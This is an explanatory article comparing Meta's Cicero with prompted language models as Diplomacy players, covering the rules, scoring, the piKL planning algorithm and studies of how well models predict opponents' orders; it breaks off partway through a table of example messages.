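# Prompted Language Models and Specialized Agents in Diplomacy: A Comparison with Meta's Cicero

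## The game of Diplomacy and the two kinds of AI player

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Each player commands one power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and tries to control most of the map. Before every move the players talk in private, make deals, and sometimes break them. The only element of chance is the random assignment of countries at the start.

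Researchers have written programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s, but for decades these were far weaker than people. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that learned from records of human games and reached human level in the complete game, including conversation. More recently, general-purpose language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, have played the complete game from written instructions alone. Comparing the two kinds of player requires some knowledge of the rules, because what counts as a good order, a useful message or a broken promise depends on them.

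### Map, turns and orders

The board has 75 sea, coastal and inland regions, and 34 of them contain a supply center. Players may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each center they own. Every power begins with three centers and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The other 12 centers start neutral, and players usually capture them within the first few moves. After that, a player can gain centers only by taking them from other players.

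Play opens in spring 1901. Each year has a spring turn and a fall turn. In both, the players negotiate, then each secretly writes one order for every unit they own, and all the orders take effect at once. Units forced out of their region by an attack retreat or leave the board. Centers change hands only after the fall turn, when players capture the centers their units occupy. In winter, players with more centers than units may build new units on their vacant home centers, and players with fewer centers than units must remove the extra units. Players do not negotiate during retreats or in winter.

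There are four kinds of order. A unit can hold (stay where it is) or move to an adjacent region, though armies cannot enter the sea and fleets cannot go inland. It can support another unit, giving up its own move to add its strength to that unit's move or hold. A fleet at sea can convoy an army from one coast to another. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a single turn offers between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders, while a chess position offers fewer than 100 legal moves. No program can check every combination, and each player has to choose without knowing what the other six have written.

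An order to move an army into the sea is invalid. Under the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the army holds, while a computer version of the game rejects the order. A valid order may still fail because another unit blocks it, and an order that succeeds may still be a bad move. Studies of AI players sometimes report only one of these kinds of error, so it matters which one a percentage describes.

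### Why players need each other

All units have the same strength, and a region has room for only one, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. For example, if a Turkish army holds Bulgaria, an Italian army in neighboring Greece cannot take it alone.

- Italy orders Greece to Bulgaria without help. The attack has a strength of 1 and so does the defense. At equal strength nothing moves, a result that players call a bounce or a standoff.
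- Italy asks Austria, which has an army in Serbia, for help. Austria orders Serbia to support the move from Greece to Bulgaria. The attack now has a strength of 2 against 1, so the Italian army enters Bulgaria and the Turkish army has to retreat.
- Austria makes the same promise but orders Serbia to hold. Italy attacks at 1 against 1, bounces, and learns why only when all the orders come out.

Most negotiation in Diplomacy concerns favors of this sort. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that introduced Cicero, illustrates the system with such a deal. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria, and Austria answers that Serbia will support the move from Greece.

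The deal also has to be exact. A support order names the move it supports, so if Austria supports an attack on Bulgaria and the Italian army goes elsewhere, the support is wasted. The attack can fail even if Austria keeps its word. If a second Turkish army, in Rumania, attacks Serbia on the same turn, it cuts the Austrian support even though it fails to take Serbia, and the Italian attack bounces. The Italian player can tell this from a betrayal because everyone sees the orders afterwards, but a count of failed attacks would not distinguish the two.

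Defenders also need allies. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France sends an army from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, and a single German army from Munich cannot stop it. An Italian attack on Marseilles cuts that support, leaving the French and German armies equally strong, so neither enters Burgundy.

### Talk that binds nobody

The rulebook sets aside 30 minutes for negotiation before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Players may say anything to anyone, and no spoken or written agreement binds them to an order. In one of the rulebook's diagrams, Russia falsely tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. As a result, the German army in Berlin cannot move to Prussia, and the German fleet that was to replace it in Berlin cannot move either.

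Game theorists call this kind of talk cheap talk because messages don't directly affect the result or restrict what the sender does later, but it can still be very useful. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) added a simple negotiation procedure to programs that had previously played in silence. The programs exchanged formal contracts about their next orders, not sentences. When the contracts were binding, the negotiating programs won up to about 2.5 times as often as silent programs with the same underlying skill. When contracts could be broken, programs that broke them won almost three times as often as those that always complied. But when most of the other players punished contract-breaking, simple contract-breakers won less often than programs that kept every agreement.

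People seem to learn the same lesson by playing. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023) warn beginners that a player who lies consistently will run out of willing allies. A lie that wins a center this year can lose the support needed for the next three. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) also say in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that long-term trust can be critical precisely because private promises do not bind.

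In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely in private. No-press Diplomacy has the same map, orders and rules but allows no messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) notes that players can still use orders as signals. For example, an unrequested support order for a neighbor's unit can serve as an offer of friendship. The no-press variant is useful for research because it shows how well a program chooses orders when it cannot negotiate, but a good result is not evidence that the program has any ability to negotiate.

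### How games end and how players score

A player who reaches 18 of the 34 centers wins outright, which is called a solo victory. Solo victories are uncommon among experienced players, who tend to combine against a leader. Otherwise, the survivors may agree on a draw, or the game may stop at an in-game date fixed in advance. Cicero's games against people ended after the in-game year 1908.

When a game ends without a solo winner, a scoring rule divides the credit. Draw-size scoring gives all survivors equal shares. Sum-of-squares scoring, which Cicero's league used, gives each player the square of their center count divided by the sum of everyone's squares. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) also uses this formula for most of its experiments. For example, if a game stops with four survivors on 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers, the squares are 144, 100, 64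 and 16, which add up to 324, so the leader's share is 144/324, or about 44%.

| Centers | Square | Sum-of-squares share | Draw-size share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 44% | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 31% | 25% |
| 8 | 64 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 5% | 25% |

Because center counts are squared, the leader, with three times as many centers as the weakest survivor, gets nine times the score. Squaring also affects which opponent the leader gains most from attacking. Taking one more center from the weakest player would raise the leader's share to about 49%, while taking it from the player in second place would raise it to about 51%. Under draw-size scoring, neither capture changes any player's score unless it eliminates someone or leads to a solo victory. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) explains in its account of the website webDiplomacy that a solo winner gets all the points in both systems.

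With seven players, an equal share is one seventh, or 14.3%. An average well above that means only that a player did better than the others at the same tables. Cicero's average of 25.8% is not comparable to the 23.0% given in *DipLLM* (2025), which describes a language model with additional training for no-press play. Cicero played against people in full-press games, while one copy of the DipLLM model played against six copies of another program in games where players could not communicate.

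Some studies of language models don't use this scale. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France against six copies of one small model, up to the year 1925. Their score is the last year in which France was still alive, plus its number of centers, plus one point for each year by which a solo victory came early. One extra center therefore counts as much as one extra year of survival, and the total can't be converted into a share of a pot.

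### Models, training and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It writes sentences by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model may have billions of them. Training changes the parameters to bring the output closer to some target.

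Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on a narrower set of examples. Cicero's dialogue model was pretrained on text from the internet, and Meta's team then fine-tuned it on conversations from 40,408 webDiplomacy games, which contained almost 13 million messages between players. A model trained this way learns to write what a person would probably have written in the same position, which is sometimes what a mediocre player would have written.

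In reinforcement learning, a program learns from results instead of examples. It tries actions, receives a reward such as the final score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In self-play, its opponents are copies of itself, which gives it an unlimited supply of practice games. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods will reach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, given enough computing power. No such guarantee exists for Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did poorly in games with several human players, because the program had learned habits that potential human allies did not share. This is the main reason Cicero's designers kept its self-play close to human behavior.

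In prompting, the user gives the model a text, called the prompt, that describes the situation and the task, and the model continues from there with its parameters unchanged. The developer of a modern chat model has already fine-tuned it a good deal, and its pretraining text presumably included some writing about Diplomacy, but a prompted player has not been trained specifically to play the game.

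### Cicero and the prompted player

Cicero combines a 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model with a separate planner. The planner starts by predicting what people would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It adjusts this prediction with an algorithm called piKL, which weighs likely human behavior against each player's advantage, and then picks orders for Cicero's units. The planner passes these orders to the dialogue model as an "intent", together with orders that would suit the recipient, and the dialogue model writes a message to match. Several filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan, or reveal too much. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn. The dialogue model therefore has little influence on which orders Cicero gives, though the conversation affects the planner's predictions.

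In a prompted player, a single general-purpose model both negotiates and chooses orders, and an ordinary program called the scaffold handles the rest. The scaffold of Duffy and colleagues describes the board in text, listing the nearest enemy units and unclaimed centers for each of the player's own units. It adds recent orders, the state of relations with other powers and a private diary. It prompts the model for messages, delivers them, and then prompts it for orders with a list of all the legal ones. If the reply is late, garbled or invalid, the scaffold tries again, and if that fails, it makes the unit hold. No learned planner corrects a poor choice, but a newer model can be swapped in without retraining. Duffy and colleagues ran games with models of many sizes, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that one with 24 billion parameters could finish a full-press game for about a dollar. Every's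 *AI Diplomacy*, a public version of the idea launched in June 2025, entered 18 models and streamed the games.

Any comparison between these designs has to separate tactical skill, honesty about intentions, and results. Tactical skill is the quality of the orders: whether they are valid, whether a unit's support matches the move it is meant to help, and whether the whole set anticipates the other players' likely moves. A prompted model can write a persuasive letter about an attack and then send the fleet that was supposed to join it to the wrong place.

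A Diplomacy player lies when it sends a message that contradicts its plan at the time. For example, the Austrian player lies if it promises support into Bulgaria while planning to hold. If it means the promise but changes its plan after a message from Turkey, it has broken a promise but hasn't lied. The orders are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of the player's plan when the message was sent. Cicero and a prompted player leave very different records.

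Final scores are the hardest results to interpret because they reflect a player's orders, its messages and the quality of its opponents all at once. Duffy and colleagues compared two of their strongest models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, with and without messages. In full-press games, which allow messages, the two finished 0.65 points apart on the study's scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without messages, o3 finished 3.1 points ahead, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbors in the full-press games made it reluctant to take their territory.

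## Predicting opponents: Cicero's planning and a language model's general knowledge

Diplomacy players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously, so a player who supports another player's unit has to guess what that unit will be ordered to do. Cicero makes this guess with a planner, which computes how likely each opponent is to choose each plausible set of orders. A prompted player relies on what its language model learned about people and Diplomacy during training.

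### Self-play and habits that people do not share

Cicero's designers kept its self-play close to human behavior because an earlier program, DORA, had been strong in two-player games but weak among humans. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how DORA learned entirely from games against itself. On every practice turn, it listed a few candidate orders for each player, looked one turn ahead, and searched for an equilibrium, where no player would gain by switching to another candidate. Because good combinations of orders are very rare among the legal ones, DORA also made small changes to promising candidates, altering a few neighboring units at a time, and added the improved versions to its list.

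DORA played 26 games of France vs. Austria, a two-player variant with the same map and rules as standard Diplomacy, against top players of the variant. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, an agent's score depended on which other agents were playing. One copy of DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an older program trained on human games. An equal share would be 14.3%. One copy of SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. The researchers then trained DORA a second time with a different random seed. Each version scored between 3% and 8% when one copy of it played six copies of the other.

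A weak player would not have beaten SearchBot so heavily when copies of that player filled the other seats, so these scores suggest that the programs had incompatible habits. Suppose France and Germany would both gain by attacking a neighbor together. One has to attack and the other has to support, and it may not matter much which does which, but the support order must name the right move. Programs that always divide these roles the same way will do well together, but a newcomer that expects the opposite roles will keep supporting attacks that never come. Two-player games need no such agreement, which is why self-play was enough there.

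DORA's opponents in those seven-player games were programs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later no-press tournament in which DORA played 50 games, each against six humans. It averaged a score of 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. That score is close to an equal one-seventh share in a field that ranged from beginners to experts, so "weak among humans" here means ordinary rather than hopeless. One of three experts who reviewed its games without knowing which program had played them noted that it seemed to predict people's moves poorly. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack.

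The opposite approach is to train a network on human games to output the orders a person would probably give. Such a network predicts people fairly well but plays badly, because it copies their mistakes and does not look ahead. In one test with a mixed pool of programs, an imitation policy averaged 7.9%, while a program that searched among the same policy's suggestions averaged 31.3%. Adding messages creates another weakness, because the network can learn accidental links between what people write and what they order.

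### piKL: better than people, but not too different

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, who ran that pool test, proposed piKL, the algorithm in Cicero's planner, as a compromise. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. Write π for a player's policy, τ for the anchor policy learned from human games, and u(π) for the score the player can expect, given the policies of everyone else. piKL looks for the π that maximizes

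U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the sum of π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all actions a. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on actions that are rare under the anchor policy τ. The number λ, called the anchor strength, sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. The player simply imitates the anchor policy when λ is very large and pursues only score when λ is near zero.

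piKL finds the policy by repetition. In each round it takes the current predictions for the other players, computes the expected score Q(a) of every candidate action against them, and sets

p(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means that the planner then rescales the numbers to add up to 1. Each action therefore starts with its human probability, which the planner raises or lowers according to the action's value.

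Suppose the Italian player wants Austrian support into Bulgaria, and the anchor policy, given a friendly promise, assigns a probability of 80% to Austria supporting the attack and 20% to Austria holding. Austria can expect a final score of 0.3 if it supports and 0.5 if it holds. These numbers are invented, and the gap between the two scores is larger than one turn would usually produce.

| λ | Weight of supporting | Weight of holding | Prediction |
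|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × exp(0.3) = 1.08 | 0.2 × exp(0.5) = 0.33 | 77% support, 23% hold |
| 0.1 | 0.8 × exp(3) = 16.1 | 0.2 × exp(5) = 29.7 | 35% support, 65% hold |

At λ = 1 the planner predicts that Austria will keep its word, since people in that position usually do, but at λ = 0.1 it predicts a betrayal, because Austria has too much to gain from one. Moving from the anchor policy (0.8, 0.2) to (0.35, 0.65) raises Austria's expected score by 0.09, from 0.34 to 0.43. The penalty for this move is λ times the divergence between the two policies, which is about 0.47. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.047, which is smaller than the gain, but at λ = 1 it is 0.47, which is larger.

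One round is not enough because Austria's best order depends on Italy's, and Italy's depends on Austria's. piKL repeats the update for every player and keeps a running average, in which round t has weight 1/t and the average of all earlier rounds has the remaining weight. Suppose the first round at λ = 0.1 gives (0.35, 0.65), and in the second round Italy's predicted orders have changed so that both Austrian options are worth the same. The update then returns the anchor policy (0.8, 0.2), and the average becomes about (0.58, 0.42). A third round would move the average only a third of the way toward that round's result, so the predictions settle instead of cycling.

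Jacob and colleagues proved that the averaged policy stays within a bounded distance of the anchor policy, and that this bound shrinks as λ grows. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, they also proved that the averaged policy comes close to an equilibrium of the original game, with an error that λ controls. Neither result shows that the method will do well when it plays with six people, so the evidence for it in Diplomacy comes from experiments.

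The program predicted human orders in 226 no-press games that it had not trained on, and played against six copies of the imitation policy to test its strength. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much as imitation. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly better than search with no anchor and was clearly better at predicting human orders. DORA matched only 29.1% of human orders. In chess and Go, a related form of search predicted human moves better than imitation alone, but in Diplomacy piKL improved strength and left accuracy roughly unchanged. The supplement to the Cicero paper, however, lists Diplomacy among the games in which piKL models strong players better than imitation does.

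Using a single λ means modeling every opponent as equally stubborn or equally greedy. A later version, DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), draws a new λ for each player in every round from a fixed set of values. A high λ represents a player who follows custom and keeps to the apparent agreement, while a low λ represents one who takes whatever the position offers. The prediction then covers both kinds of Austrian player. Meta's researchers found that this version played better.

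The program can also use a different λ for itself than for its opponents. If the other players mostly follow human custom, the program does best by knowing that custom and departing from it when another move works better. The other players do not know the program's λ, so while predicting their moves, the program draws its own λ from the same set as theirs. It switches to a low λ only when it chooses its actual orders.

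### How Cicero plans a turn

Conversation makes Diplomacy harder because messages change what people are likely to do, and most messages are hidden from any one player. Bakhtin and colleagues, in the Cicero paper and its supplement, describe a procedure that Cicero repeats whenever it sends or receives a message.

Cicero's planner starts from an anchor policy, a language model that Meta's team fine-tuned on webDiplomacy games to predict every player's orders from one player's point of view. Its input includes the board, recent orders, a player rating and the messages that this player has sent or received. The planner cannot examine every set of orders, so it draws 30 for each player from this model. It adds the 30 most likely of up to 1,024 sets drawn from a second policy that takes less compute to run. This second policy ignores conversation, but it was trained through self-play and sometimes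 produces strong moves that people overlook. The planner keeps the 35 of these 60 sets that are most likely under the anchor policy.

Next, Cicero predicts its opponents one at a time. If it plays Italy and has discussed a move to Venice with Austria, Austria's orders may reflect that discussion, but France's should not, because the French player doesn't know about it. A single calculation for all seven players would let the private discussion affect the prediction for France. Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL for itself and Austria, using only their shared conversation, then for itself and France, and so on.

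Each of these pairwise runs lasts 256 rounds. In every round the planner draws orders for the two players, takes the other five players' orders from the self-play policy, resolves the turn under the rules, and scores the resulting board. The λ values come from a set of six between 0.001 and 0.3. Cicero raises them when the outcome is very uncertain, based on an informal observation that people may react less to a given difference in value in such positions. On the first turn it multiplies them all by ten, so that the openings it expects and plays are as varied as human ones.

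Predicting each of the six other players separately leaves out the deals they have made with each other. For example, Germany may have agreed to support France's move into one of two regions, the Ruhr or Munich, without Cicero knowing which. If the separate predictions give each country a 50% chance of choosing each region, half of the combined predictions have Germany supporting a move that France doesn't make.

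Cicero corrects for this by drawing 1,000 combinations of orders from the separate predictions and reweighting them. Each combination's weight is its probability under the self-play policy, which predicts all players jointly, divided by the probability it would have if each player acted independently under that policy. Suppose the joint policy gives each matching pair 45% and each mismatched pair 5%, while independent choices would give each of the four pairs 25%. The matching pairs then get a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and the mismatched pairs 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Mismatches fall from half of the total weight to a tenth, so Germany's predicted orders now usually help France's move, although France's destination is still uncertain.

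Finally, Cicero picks its own orders. For each candidate, it computes the expected score against the reweighted combinations and adds λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003. This λ is near the bottom of the range Cicero assumes for other players, so the added term only weakly favors the orders humans usually choose. If the anchor policy gives one set of orders 80% and another 10%, Cicero picks the second once its expected score is about 0.006 (0.6 percentage points) higher. When two candidates are nearly equal in value, Cicero's choice depends on the conversation, and it does what it appears to have agreed to do.

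### Where the value function comes from

Every step of the planning depends on the value function, a network that estimates the final scores of all seven players from the board and recent orders. Training it only on human games would build human blunders into its estimates. For example, it would undervalue a defensive line that holds under accurate play, because many people in the records let it collapse. Self-play gives better estimates, but it also led DORA away from human play.

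Cicero therefore trained through self-play that used piKL. On each turn of a practice game, the program computed a piKL policy from its current value function. It trained the policy network toward that policy and the value network toward the scores expected under it, then sampled orders for all players. The anchor policy stayed fixed, so self-play could improve on human play without drifting far from it.

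Simulating the conversations in all these games would have taken a huge amount of computation, so Meta's team left them out. They used a variant called CoShar piKL (for "correlated and shared"), which has an anchor policy for the combined orders of all seven players. In human games, France and Germany often attack the same place on the same turn because they have talked. A network trained on these joint patterns can capture the effect of the conversations without processing any messages. The update is the same as before, except that it applies to whole combinations of orders and adds up the values for all the players.

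This saves a great deal of computing, but the value function takes no messages as input, and Cicero accounts for conversation only through its effect on the current turn's orders. Two positions with the same board and the same recent orders get the same value, even if Cicero's neighbors have been writing to it warmly in one and have stopped answering in the other. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the program did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of a game.

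### One offer and three replies

The Cicero paper illustrates the planner with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would do better to stop. Cicero has just asked England, "Do you want to call this fight off?" The researchers then tried three different replies from England.

In the first case, England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts with 85% probability that the English fleet will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its own fleet back as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast. In the second case, England answers that it can't trust France after fighting it all game. Cicero predicts an English attack with about 90% probability, keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

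In the third reply, England says it will leave the Channel if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because giving up both positions would leave it too exposed. The anchor policy alone might have gone along with the proposal, since people discussing a truce often do what they are asked, but the value function prevents this.

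Cicero treats a promise as evidence about what the other player will do, then checks whether that player would profit from breaking it, as in the Bulgarian example above. This process has no separate step for detecting lies. The researchers chose the three replies as a demonstration, and the replies do not show how often Cicero's predictions were right in its games against people.

### Diplodocus: the planner without conversation

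Diplodocus, a no-press program that Meta's researchers built at about the same time, provides cleaner evidence on the planning method. It is trained much like DORA, but with DiL-piKL in place of unrestrained search. It draws λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1 when predicting other players, and uses 0.0001 when choosing its own orders, except on the first turn. Two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, differ in the λ values used in training. As training went on, Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human orders well, whereas DORA's play became less human-like.

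In the tournament that DORA also entered, 62 people played 200 games. Each game had six humans and one program, all anonymous, with five minutes per turn. The players knew one of the seven was a program but not which one. The organizers paid players by the hour, not by result, to discourage collusion.

| Participant | Rank by Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
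| Highest-rated human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranks cover participants with at least five games, and the Elo rating adjusts for the strength of the opponents and for the country each player received. The margins are one standard error, and they are wide enough that Bakhtin and colleagues claim to have reached at least expert level in this field, but not to have beaten the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than the margins. It is the most important result for prediction because the two programs share a training method and differ mainly in whether they are kept close to human play.

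BRBot learned the best reply to opponents who play exactly like the imitation policy. That policy makes bad blunders more often than people do, so BRBot learned to rely on mistakes that real opponents did not always make. Its result against humans was too close to those of Diplodocus to tell which played better, but in a varied pool of programs, both versions of Diplodocus scored 28% or 29%, while BRBot scored 18%.

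Experts who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak. They also said that Diplodocus-High tended to keep proposing an alliance through its moves after the other player had declined it, while Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and could lose goodwill it had just earned.

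At its best, Diplodocus used human expectations effectively. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus often played Germany with fleets instead of armies. This left Germany's western border open to France, but most French players thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat and did not attack. In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centers, then made peace by repeatedly supporting his units where they stood. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, it attacked at once.

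Zijlstra still doesn't play the German opening himself, although he suspects it would improve his average, because the whole game then depends on one neighbor's restraint. Diplodocus, which maximized expected score, did play it, and it predicted human players well enough for the gamble to succeed.

### What a prompted model has instead

A prompted player relies on its language model's broad knowledge of how people bargain, hold grudges, flatter and panic, learned from an enormous amount of text. It can use a rival's whole message, including a resentful tone that Cicero's lists of orders cannot express, and some scaffolds also let it keep written notes on its rivals. But it has no separate anchor policy, value function or search, so the standard design doesn't turn a guess about Austria into probabilities, test candidate orders against a thousand combinations of replies, or score the resulting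 positions.

Whether general knowledge makes up for this depends first on how well such models predict orders. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They took positions from human no-press games on webDiplomacy, gave a model the board and one player's orders, and had it predict the other players' orders and then the next board. They prompted two versions of GPT-6, Luna and Sol, and fine-tuned two much smaller Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples. They compared these models with a lookup of the order each unit most often receives and with DipNet, the imitation policy from *No Press Diplomacy*, which was trained on more than 150,000 human games.

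| Predictor | Correct orders, all units | Correct orders, units in contact with another player's |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent order for the unit | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | 16.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned, with three earlier phases | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| DipNet | 45.9% | 43.0% |

GPT-6-Sol predicted orders no better than the lookup, which ignores the position. DipNet, a specialized network from 2019, got more than twice as many right. This suggests that general knowledge about people does not enable a model to predict what particular fleets and armies will do without some training on the game.

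However, the test put the prompted models at a disadvantage. They ran at low reasoning effort and received neither the map nor a list of legal orders, so they had to remember which regions are adjacent. Most scaffolds for prompted players supply at least some of this information. Much of the models' difficulty also seems to have come from working out the board position. When Ni and colleagues gave GPT-6-Sol the orders of all seven players, leaving nothing to guess, it produced the correct next board on only 10.1% of movement turns. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B reached 30.8%, and 87.7% after training on 320,000 examples.

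DORA's 29.1% in the earlier study supports the same conclusion, although it comes from different games and the figures are not strictly comparable. DORA was trained without human games, so a model can match a fair share of human orders just by choosing legal and sensible moves. A model that fails to track the map will miss those orders, even if it has extensive knowledge of human nature.

A scaffold can correct some of this with ordinary software. Given only one player's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the complete next board correctly in 7.5% of cases. Accuracy rose to 11.9% when the prompt also asked for the other players' orders, and to 17.1% when a rules engine worked out the results of those predicted orders. DipNet reached 24.7% with the same engine. Nearly all the correct predictions came in retreats and winter adjustments, where orders rarely conflict. On movement turns, every method,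 including DipNet, stayed below 2%, because one wrong order among about thirty units can make the whole prediction wrong.

### Messages and overconfident plans

Seeing players' messages barely helped language models predict orders, even though reading messages should be where they have the advantage. Ni and colleagues repeated the test on games with conversation and showed the models the messages that one player had sent or received during the turn. GPT-6-Sol's accuracy on the other players' orders rose from 31.8% to 32.9%, and GPT-6-Luna's did not improve. (These figures are higher than those in the table because the scoring counts cases with no orders to predict as correct.) GPT-6-Sol's share of fully correct boards rose from 8.9% to 11.1%, but it also rose to 10.2% when the researchers blanked out the text of the messages, so only 0.9 of the 2.2 percentage points gained came from what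 the players had written.

That seems at odds with Cicero, whose predictions can change from an English retreat to an English attack because of one reply. The two findings can both be true, since Cicero's example is a turn that depends on one answer, while 44% of the cases in the newer test contained no messages. The models in that test also saw only the current turn's messages, so they could not check whether a player had kept promises made in earlier turns. Even so, the small model that the researchers fine-tuned on games with conversation gained only about one point from the messages, so the difficulty is not limited to prompted models.

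Bad predictions matter because plans depend on them. In another experiment, the researchers used a language model to simulate the game. DipNet chose one player's orders for ten phases on the simulated boards, and the researchers then replayed those orders in the real game against six DipNet opponents. They counted a plan as successful if the player ended with at least as many centers as it started with. When GPT-6-Sol simulated the game, 83.6% of plans succeeded in the simulation, but only 39.8% succeeded in the real game. When DipNet was given the true board on every turn, 65.0% succeeded.

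Part of that drop comes from the set-up, since orders written for an imagined board no longer fit once the real one differs. A prompted player sees the true position every turn and can correct itself. The optimism is still a problem, because the imagined opponents were too cooperative. When GPT-6-Sol was told what the other players would actually order, it judged 41.0% of the plans successful, which was almost exactly right.

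Difficulty predicting opponents also limits how much search can help. Ni and colleagues had an agent propose up to ten sets of orders per turn and used a fine-tuned Qwen model to pick the best. This helped almost as much as using the real rules engine when the model knew the opponents' orders, but when it had to predict them, adding candidates brought almost no benefit. The predicted gain kept rising while the real one did not, because a longer list gives the model more chances to find a plan that it overrates. They recommend planning against a range of possible opponent actions instead of one guess, as Cicero did with its 1,000 weighted combinations.

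Evidence from complete games between language models is less direct. Duffy and colleagues found that models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking based on users' preferences, also tended to do better in their Diplomacy games, but a final score cannot show whether better predictions were the reason. The researchers also had the models rate their relations with one another. In more than 40% of its relationships, GPT-4o gave a less friendly rating than the other power did, for instance by listing a power as an enemy when that power had rated it as neutral. Llama 4 Maverick gave the friendlier rating about as often. The mismatch tended to grow as models became more capable. However, the ratings describe attitudes rather than predict orders, and a player may have good reason to distrust a neighbor that rates it as friendly.

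None of these studies gives a prompted model the map, the legal orders and the full conversation, lets it reason at length, and then compares its predictions with those of Cicero's planner on the same turns. They also don't ask the model for probabilities, which are more useful to a planner than a single best guess. Fine-tuning clearly helps with prediction, and *DipLLM* applies it to choosing orders, but this doesn't show how much a better prompt alone could help. The opponents matter too. Cicero's anchor policy describes how people play on webDiplomacy, whereas most prompted players have faced other language models, and none of these studies measured how well a model predicts what other language models will do.

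## How Cicero ties its messages to its planned moves

Cicero's dialogue model writes each message to match an intent, meaning the orders that the planner has picked for Cicero and the recipient. In an example from *CICERO* (2022), Meta's announcement of the system, Cicero is playing France and the intent has England supporting a French move into Burgundy. The dialogue model might then write, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

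### One position, three intents

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the orders that the sender and the recipient would most likely give if nobody sent any further messages. It covers the current turn through the next turn in which units move. Each message has its own intent, because a reply can change what both players are likely to do.

The supplement to the Cicero paper gives an invented training example in which Turkey writes to Austria in the fall of 1902. The dialogue model receives the conversation so far, the recent orders, the board and the intent. In the intent, the Turkish fleet in the Aegean Sea moves to the Ionian Sea with support from the Austrian fleet in Greece. In the target message, Turkey asks Austria for that support and explains that it can't have Italy in the Aegean. The request follows from the intent, but the model has to come up with the reason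 and the wording.

To show how much the intent matters, the researchers had Cicero's dialogue model write messages as England from a single position under three different intents.

| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without threatening Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support for the convoy and predicts that France will fall | Asks how Germany will open and mentions a chance at Belgium |
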